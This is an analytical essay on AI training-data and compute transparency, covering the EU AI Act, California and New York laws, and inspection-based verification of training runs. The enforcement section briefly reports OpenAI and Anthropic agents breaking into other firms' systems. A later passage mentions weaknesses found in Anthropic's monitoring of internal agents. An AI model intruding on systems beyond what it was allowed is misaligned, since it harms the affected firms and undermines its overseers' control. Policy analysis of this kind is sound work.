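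Under these rules, OpenAI would not have had to name Wikipedia as a source of GPT-3's training data, although it did so in the GPT-3 paper. Leaving the books aside, GPT-3's public datasets were Common Crawl, with 410 billion tokens, and Wikipedia, with 3 billion, or 0.7% of their combined total. But OpenAI would have had to list many of the websites behind WebText2, which it did not do in the paper.

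The AI Office may check whether a developer has filled in the template correctly, but it will not check whether particular works were in the training data. A developer that breaks the rules can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### What OpenAI wrote about GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) shows how little a frontier developer can publish under these rules. It is seven pages long and gives the size of the text data as more than 10 trillion tokens.

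The only dataset it names is Common Crawl, for text. OpenAI also ticked the boxes for public image, audio and video datasets but named none. Under the 3% rule, it could leave out every image dataset only if none made up more than 3% of the total, which would take at least 34 datasets. The same goes for audio and video. OpenAI may have used that many small datasets for each, but it seems more likely that the list is incomplete.

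The template instructs developers to list the top 10% of domains and suggests a downloadable file, but OpenAI gave categories instead of domain names, such as patent repositories, government resources and "region-specific portals". OpenAI could cite the Commission's notice, which describes a list "in a summarised narrative form", but this is a weak defence given the template's instructions. OpenAI answered the yes-or-no question about commercial licences with "Other", an option it added itself.

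Some of the answers are informative. OpenAI says it generated training data with GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, so a verifier can identify earlier models that contributed to this one and might have to count their compute. OpenAI also says its web crawling ran from roughly March 2013 to May 2026. The company was founded in December 2015, so the earliest pages must have come from someone else's crawl.

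### Who has published a summary

The duty to publish has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the large developers ignored it for most of the first year. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* notes that OpenAI, Google and Mistral released GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Mistral 3 without meaningful summaries. More than six months after the template came out, Blankvoort and Pandit (2026) could not find such a summary from any major provider.

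That changed as enforcement approached. The AI Accountability Lab, the Dublin group that grades the summaries, had found 39 by 7 August 2026 (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, 2026). Its later tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, lists 80. Anthropic now has summaries for nine releases. In August the lab knew of only one Chinese developer with a summary, MiniMax, but ByteDance, Tencent and DeepSeek now have them too.

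Every graded summary from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI got a C or C+ for transparency and between a C and a D+ for usefulness. The best marks went to small European projects such as Pleias and the Swiss model Apertus. In August the group complained that no developer had named the specific websites it crawled, and that most of those who named Common Crawl did not say which version. Common Crawl publishes a new collection at intervals, so without the version nobody can look up which pages a model trained on.

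The group also lists 46 models that it thinks need a summary and do not have one. Google made 14 of them. Four are IBM's Granite models and two are Writer's Palmyra models, although IBM and Writer had the two highest scores in Stanford's 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index. A company can apparently be very open with researchers and still be late in publishing the summaries the EU requires. But some of the missing summaries may exist, because the group calls its list preliminary and describes summaries as very difficult to find, and Maynard notes that nobody keeps a central register.

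### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, as the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced. The AI Omnibus, a package of amendments, had postponed other parts of the Act but not these powers. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), the rules for high-risk AI systems now start in December 2027, or in August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. Developers of general-purpose models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to bring them into compliance.

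The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. For the previous year, it had relied on what WSGR Data Advisor (2026) describes as technical compliance dialogues. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) reports that the requests went to more than 30 companies. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web, 2026) describes two sets of questions, one on the safety of the most advanced models and the other on copyright and transparency. The second set was aimed especially at companies that had stayed out of the dialogues or published no summary.

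The requests may explain part of the rise from 39 summaries to 80, though developers also released many new models in those months. Because the answers are confidential, the public cannot tell whether any company has had to give the AI Office a compute total.

The first serious test of the Act began in October, when the AI Office started looking into OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents had broken into other firms' systems. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers dispute how far the Act reaches. The case has little to do with training data, but its outcome could matter a good deal for internal models. The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) notes that the Commission can evaluate a model only once it is on the market, so a developer that keeps its strongest model to itself may escape this scrutiny.

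### California, New York and the White House accord

California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires the closest American counterpart to the EU summary. Developers of generative AI systems offered to Californians must post a summary of their training datasets on their websites. The summary covers the sources or owners of the datasets, whether they contain copyrighted or personal material, and the number of data points. The law allows "general ranges" for that number but does not define them, so a developer can choose ranges even wider than the EU's.

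xAI sued to overturn AB 2013 just before it took effect. The company argued that the law would force it to give up trade secrets and would violate its freedom of speech. In March 2026 a federal judge declined to suspend the law while the case went on. A few months later xAI published its EU summary for Grok 4.5, so it evidently could describe its data in broad terms. That does not defeat its argument, because California's demand for the sources or owners of datasets could require more than the EU's categories do.

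California's SB 53, which deals with catastrophic risk, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later stages such as reinforcement learning. Its heaviest duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework and a report with each new model, and report serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The law uses compute to decide who is covered but does not require anyone to publish the figure, so a developer that says a model is covered reveals only that its training used more than 10^26 operations.

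SB 53 does apply to internal models. Developers must send the state quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, according to *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026). But the law does not specify what information about the models these summaries should include.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it closely resembles SB 53 and uses the same compute threshold. A new state office will receive the reports.

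The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary. Reuters reported in December that six companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year. The minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors may start work before the standards are set. The auditors could be more useful to a verifier than either state law because they can look at a company's records. That depends on whether the standards cover training runs and who can read the results.

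| Rule | Parameter count | Training compute | Training data | Who sees the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes | Yes | Yes | AI Office on request; the public gets only the data summary |
| AB 2013 | No | No | Yes, in outline | Public |
| SB 53 | No | Only as a threshold | No | Public and state officials |
| RAISE Act | No | Only as a threshold | No | Public and state officials |
| White House accord | Not yet clear | Not yet clear | Not yet clear | The auditors; others not yet clear |

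### Is a confidential figure good evidence?

Supporters of confidential reporting say it meets developers' objections. Charnock and colleagues make this case about internal models. They accept that disclosure can harm a company, for example by alerting rivals to a new pretraining run long before release. They propose that developers publish summaries and give sensitive details to regulators or trusted third parties through secure channels. The EU's notification rule shows why this makes sense, because a notice that a company is about to train a model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP is useful to the Commission and would be at least as useful to a competitor.

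Critics can reply that outsiders cannot test a confidential figure. This is a strong argument, though Open Future and the AI Accountability Lab do not make it in quite this form and mostly object to vagueness. Outsiders can find inconsistencies in the figures for GPT-3, Llama 2 and an early Anthropic model only because those figures are public. If the same figures were in a confidential file in Brussels, a handful of officials would have to find the errors while also dealing with dozens of other companies.

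The two positions are compatible, because confidentiality prevents most of the harm from reporting a number but doesn't show that the number is true. The threat of a fine helps somewhat. A company with €20 billion in turnover risks a fine of up to €600 million if it misleads the AI Office, whereas a chief executive who exaggerates at an investment conference usually risks much less. A declaration under the Act is therefore better evidence than a boast, but it is good evidence only if someone with access to the company's records checks it. The AI Office may also evaluate the finished model, but that would not reveal how much compute was used to train it.

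These rules also allow public disclosure to fall while declarations to regulators rise. Wan and colleagues gave OpenAI and Anthropic no points for compute in 2025, when the EU began requiring developers to have a compute total on file for each new model. A company can meet the AI Office's requirement with a total given to two significant figures and still score zero for compute on the index. It can also treat the public summary as all that anyone is entitled to see. OpenAI's legally required summary for GPT-6 Astra gives fewer numbers about the training text than the company volunteered for GPT-3.

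## What evidence a verifier can still rely on

The missing numbers matter more to a verifier for some kinds of model than for others. A verifier can examine the files, code and training text of a few models, but for the strongest ones it may have only a rough estimate by outsiders, or nothing.

The table below lists the evidence anyone can get without inspections or legal powers. "Physical evidence" here means something a verifier can examine directly, such as a model's file.

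| Kind of model | Example | Size | Compute | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully documented | OLMo 2 | Published claim and physical evidence (the file) | Published claim | Published claim and physical evidence (the dataset) |
| Open-weight, thinly documented | DeepSeek-V3 | Published claim and physical evidence (the file) | Published claim (tokens and chip-hours) | Published claim about the amount, almost nothing about sources |
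| API-only | GPT-5 | Estimate | Estimate | Published claim, in broad terms |
| Internal | A model its developer has not released | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

Frontier models fall mostly in the last two rows. The best models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are internal before release and API-only afterwards. According to Charnock and colleagues, Anthropic's staff used its Mythos model widely late in its development, when outsiders had no access to it.

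Customers of an API-only model also can't tell whether it is the model the developer described. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), which proposes a public trust that would supply training data, gives the example of a developer that trains a model on the trust's data, secretly trains it further on text it collected itself, and deploys the second version. The paper proposes that the cloud company compute a short code, called a hash, from the weights it is asked to run and compare it with the hash of the approved weights. This doesn't work for a developer that runs its models on its own computers, as Google does, and the trust can do very little if nobody else has the final weights.

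### What a verifier loses

A verifier can test a published number against other evidence. For example, DeepSeek's token count and chip-hours together imply a plausible speed for its chips, whereas a much larger or smaller token count would have implied an implausible one. Charnock and colleagues similarly argue that disclosures about internal models create a record against which outsiders can check later claims.

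Employees can also contradict a published number. Baker and colleagues counted 287 listed contributors to GPT-4, excluding Microsoft staff, and 1,254 to Gemini. If OpenAI had published a false compute total for GPT-4, some of the GPT-4 contributors would probably have noticed and could have reported it. Employees can't do this for a figure that the company gives a regulator in confidence and never shows them.

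A regulator could recover some of this by having employees confirm the declaration. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests that companies periodically submit statements from at least five employees in different divisions that no prohibited research is under way. A regulator could require similar statements about a compute total, although a company intent on cheating would try to pick employees willing to confirm a false figure.

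A verifier also loses recent models that it could use to calibrate its estimates. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, audited the public record on 62 models up to August 2026. All 35 open-weight models had a figure for training compute, but 19 of the 27 closed ones had none, including every closed model from 2026. Costa chose the models and does not present them as a census. Many of the compute figures are Epoch AI's estimates, so developers probably disclosed totals for fewer than eight of the closed models.

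Only seven of the 62 models had both a compute figure and a result on METR's time-horizon test, which measures how long a task can be before a model fails half the time. All seven are closed, and none is from 2026. To infer compute from this test, a verifier would have to fit a curve to those seven and extend it to newer models.

The test has also changed. Costa compared seven models' results on the old and new versions and found that an eightfold difference between two models on the old scale becomes roughly a twelvefold difference on the new one, with a plausible range of 8 to 18. A curve fitted to old results therefore can't be applied to new ones without adjustment.

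Costa also warns against treating the missing figures as missing at random, because whether a model has one depends on its developer and its date. A curve fitted to the models with figures may therefore not fit the rest.

### When silence stops being a signal

If most developers published their training compute, a verifier could reasonably be suspicious of one that didn't. Once nearly all developers withhold it, withholding it is much weaker grounds for suspicion.

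Suppose that 100 out of every 1,000 developers have made a large undeclared training run, and that all 100 keep quiet about their compute. Before considering silence, a verifier would put the chance that any one developer has made such a run at 10%. If 20% of the other 900 developers are also silent, there are 280 silent developers in total, and the chance that a silent one has made an undeclared run is 100 ÷ 280, or about 36%, more than triple the initial 10%. If 95% of the 900 are silent, the total is 955, and the chance is 100 ÷ 955, or about 10.5%, barely above the initial 10%.

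As long as every guilty developer is silent, the calculation has a simple form:

chance of guilt, given silence = initial chance of guilt ÷ share of all developers that are silent

In Stanford's 2025 transparency index, 11 of the 13 companies did not meet the criterion for reporting the compute of their final training run. When silence is that common, a verifier who starts with the same 10% suspicion would raise it only to about 12% if a company doesn't report. The 10% is an assumption, but any other starting figure would also rise by less than a fifth, because the calculation divides it by 11/13.

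The assumption that guilty developers always stay silent is more questionable, since some might publish a false figure. Suppose 20 of the 100 guilty developers do. If 95% of the 900 innocent developers are silent, only 45 of them publish anything, so the chance that a published figure comes from a guilty developer is 20 ÷ 65, or about 31%. The chance that a silent developer is guilty is 80 ÷ 935, or under 9%. A verifier would then have more reason to investigate the few companies that publish than the many that don't, which would give developers little incentive to be open. If only 20% of the innocent developers were silent, less than 3% of published figures would come from guilty ones.

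A legal duty to answer would make silence informative again. If 100 of 1,000 developers were guilty, and all of them refused to tell a verifier how much compute they had used, along with 1% of the innocent developers, then 100 of the 109 refusers, or about 92%, would be guilty. Baker and colleagues note that a verifier could presume that a refusal to cooperate indicates a violation, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation. But a guilty developer that knew this would give a false figure, and the verifier would need some way to check it.

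### The case for public disclosure

Some people, mostly researchers outside the companies, think the decline in disclosure is undermining verification of frontier AI. Stanford HAI, for example, argues that withholding training code makes it harder for outsiders to audit how a model was developed and to validate claims about its safety.

The best argument for this position is that the alternatives are not ready. Baker and colleagues expect that developers could get around verification based on chips and monitoring devices until engineers solve a long list of problems. Inspectors could visit data centres today, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), but the highest level of auditing, which uses continuous monitoring to catch active deception, is "not yet technically and organizationally feasible". Until somebody builds such a system, a foreign government or a university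 has to work with published claims and forensic evidence.

Even a good inspection system would have trouble with models that already exist. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes chip logs that would let inspectors find a prohibited run from the past few months. A model trained before the logging began would have none. If governments agreed on inspections in 2028, they would have to reconstruct a 2026 training run from whatever records its developer had kept. OpenAI's difficulty in finding the books it had used for GPT-3 shows how unreliable that can be. A figure the developer published in 2026 would at least have been set before anyone knew what the agreement would require.

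Governments would also find it hard to negotiate a limit on training compute without knowing how much existing models used. Confidential declarations could provide these figures within one country, but rival countries are unlikely to show each other such declarations before they have an agreement.

These are good arguments that public numbers are useful when there are no inspections, but they don't establish that a verifier with access to a company's chips and files would lose much without them.

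### The case for inspection

Most writers on verification have never proposed to rely on voluntary disclosure. Shavit set out a system in 2023 in which a developer could keep its model, data and methods secret from the public. It works roughly as follows:

1. Firmware on each AI chip occasionally saves a copy of the part of the model that the chip is holding in memory.
2. The developer keeps a record of every training run, including the data, the settings and the model's state at intervals.
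3. Inspectors pick a random sample of chips and ask the developer for the training record that explains each saved copy.
4. The inspectors and the developer securely check, by repeating parts of the training, that this record would have produced that copy.
5. Governments track chips from the factory, so that nobody can train a model on chips the inspectors don't know about.

The random sample doesn't have to be large. Suppose a developer uses 5% of its chips for an undeclared run, and every chip that takes part saves at least one copy. The chance that none of 60 randomly chosen chips took part is 0.95^60, or just under 5%. Inspectors would catch the run about 95% of the time, whether the developer had 10,000 chips or a million. This assumes the developer can't tamper with the firmware, which is a demanding assumption if a government is helping it.

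A verifier can also test what a developer says about its data. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) presents a method based on the fact that a model tends to do unusually well for a while on text it has just been trained on. A verifier with copies of the model from during training can check for this effect on the text the developer says it used at that point. The developer also commits in advance to the random numbers used in training, so it can't choose convenient ones afterwards. In experiments, these checks caught a wide variety of attempts to cheat, including all the known attacks on an earlier kind of proof. This is far better evidence about data than a table of sources like the one in the GPT-3 paper.

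Baker and colleagues would require declarations to include the weights, the training data, the code, and details such as how fully the chips were used. A verifier with the weights could count the parameters without needing the developer to publish the number. Baker and colleagues list open-source information, such as news reports and social media posts, among 15 supplementary methods that are too limited or too easy to evade for a verifier to depend on.

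Later surveys suggest that this is the usual view in the field. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) sorts the measures in eight proposals for international agreements into 34 categories, from on-site inspectors to monitoring researchers' employment. None covers voluntary publication of size, compute or data. Scher lists 28 mechanisms for checking restrictions on research. The closest to ordinary disclosure is keeping records and handing them over on request, which Scher ranks tenth in priority in a group of 12.

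*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) separates methods that need no cooperation from the country under suspicion from those that need its permission and those that need special rules for hardware. Nearly all the methods that could replace the figures developers no longer publish need access. A satellite can find a data centre without permission, but it can't count a model's parameters.

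The case for inspection is the better guide to what governments should build. A verifier with access to weights and chip records would lose very little by not having the figures that OpenAI and Google no longer publish, and it would be unwise to trust published figures without that access. But apart from what the EU's AI Office can demand, no verifier has this access to frontier developers yet, so for now the missing figures do make verification harder.

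### Chips outside the inspectors' reach

Inspection fails if training happens on chips the inspectors don't know about. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that finding hidden chips would be the first part of an agreement to become unworkable as dangerous models take less compute to train. Inspectors can monitor the chips they know about one at a time, and governments can track new chips from a small number of factories, but small data centres look like ordinary buildings.

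According to figures that Koopmanschap and Barten collected from Epoch AI, Epoch has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It has identified the facilities that house about 3 million, or 15% of the total. Epoch looked only for large facilities that it could confirm from public sources, so an intelligence agency could presumably do much better. Even so, Koopmanschap and Barten think hundreds of thousands of chips, and perhaps millions, have no known owner.

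Satellites can reportedly detect facilities that use more than 10 megawatts reliably, but might miss smaller ones. Ten megawatts is enough for about 10,000 H100s, which at 40% of their rated speed would pass even California's threshold of 10^26 operations in a little under ten months. A developer willing to wait that long could therefore train a model covered by both California's law and the EU's in a facility near the limit of what satellites can reliably detect.

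Knowing GPT-5's parameter count wouldn't help anyone find a hidden data centre, but forensic evidence might still reveal what one had produced. Scher's list of mechanisms includes testing models for capability gains that their developer can't explain. If a company declared a run of 10^25 FLOP and released a model that performed as though it had used ten times as much, inspectors could ask why. They would need to know how well models of known compute normally perform, which is much harder to establish now that developers disclose less. Compute estimates based on test scores are also so rough that only a large discrepancy would stand out, and a better training method could explain it.

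Inspectors would miss public figures for recent models most when calibrating this test. They could use confidential declarations instead, if those were true and covered enough developers. Even then, the test works only if the developer releases the model or lets inspectors use it.

### Models that never leave the company

Studying released models reveals little about those a company keeps to itself. Charnock and colleagues focus mainly on internal models that help with AI research, generate training data or maintain the developer's own systems. They want developers to say how these models relate to public ones, how they score on a few tests and what share of the company's internal computing they use.

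Anthropic published detailed test results for Mythos before releasing it. David Rein of METR also spent three weeks testing some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several new weaknesses. A company can therefore let an outsider examine its internal systems, but Anthropic did so by choice, and neither the test results nor the weaknesses show how large an internal model is or how much compute went into it.

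An internal model can also shape a released one through distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one, as Llama 4 Maverick did with Behemoth. In a post, Epoch AI and members of Google DeepMind's policy team divide the full compute into three parts: training the teacher, running it to produce examples, and training the student. Rules usually count only the student's training. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the compute, so an estimate of only its own training compute would miss more than 97% of the total.

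Synthetic data causes the same problem on a smaller scale. For Microsoft's phi-4, generating the data took about 25% of the pretraining compute budget. The EU counts this compute towards its threshold, but Epoch AI leaves it out of its estimates, so a company's total could differ from Epoch's without either being wrong. A verifier also could not tell from the finished model which teacher model generated the data or how much compute that took.

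Outsiders could try to set an upper bound on the compute that a company's internal models might have used by estimating the company's total computing power. OpenAI has become more open about its total. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI is the only frontier developer to have directly disclosed its capacity over time. Measured in electrical power, that capacity was about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025.

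Epoch AI converts the last figure into the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s, with a 90% range from 1.25 million to 2.19 million. At 40% of their rated speed, that many H100s would perform about 6 × 10^25 operations a day, slightly more than Epoch's median estimate for all of GPT-5's training. The range spans more than 900,000 chips, which could perform 10^26 operations in about three days. Epoch thinks OpenAI used roughly half of its compute in 2025 to serve customers, but the rest is still far too large for this kind of estimate to rule out an unannounced model.

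### Research compute

Developers spend most of their research and development compute budget on work other than the final training runs of the models they release. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares OpenAI with two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, which had to disclose their spending when they went public. The dollar amounts below for final runs and other work are calculated from the paper's percentages.

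| Company | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final runs | Final runs | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million | $4.5 billion |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million | $189 million |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million | $109 million |

The last column includes small experiments, synthetic data and models the companies trained but never released. Even a verifier who knew the exact compute of every released model would account for less than a quarter of the spending at any of the three companies.

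These are shares of spending, not of FLOP. Experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs, because jobs fail and chips stand idle between them. If OpenAI's other work got half as many operations per dollar as its final runs, those runs would account for about 18% of its R&D operations, compared with 9.6% of the spending.

The OpenAI figure is also the least certain of the three. Epoch AI based the $5 billion on documents that OpenAI showed to investors in September 2024, which included projections for the rest of the year, and could not tell how OpenAI separated training from research. For GPT-4.5 alone, it assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100s, 90 to 165 days and $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Those ranges imply a cost between $130 million and $1.2 billion. Even the high figure is only about a quarter of OpenAI's R&D compute spending, so the general finding probably still holds.

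A large undeclared run could easily fit within the $4.5 billion that OpenAI spent on other R&D computing in 2024. At $2 per chip-hour and 40% of the rated speed, a run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP on H100s would cost about $70 million, or around 1.5% of that amount. An auditor who saw only the company's annual totals would not notice it.

Developers could report how they divide their compute. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) discusses such a measure but rates it as highly sensitive, because it would show rivals how much compute a company has and how productive its research is. Companies also organise their research differently, so the same job might count as an experiment at one company and as training at another. The paper suggests software that automatically labels each job on a cluster. A verifier would have to check the labels, since a developer hiding a training run would want it labelled as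 something else.

A more thorough approach is to account for everything a cluster does, whichever model the work belongs to. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) aims to do this by monitoring the data that passes in and out of a cluster, so that its operator can prove it ran no undeclared work. With a complete account, inspectors wouldn't need to know in advance which jobs were experiments and which were training runs. The method covers only clusters inspectors already know about.

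Verifiers would still be unable to check small experiments run anywhere else. Scher cites a study of the new techniques used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that about half of them could be developed with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s, or around 10^21 FLOP. Experiments this small hardly matter for a limit on large training runs, since 10^21 FLOP is a ten-thousandth of the EU's threshold, but they matter a great deal if governments want to restrict the research itself. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. However, researchers often need much larger experiments to learn whether an idea still works at scale, and those would be easier to detect.
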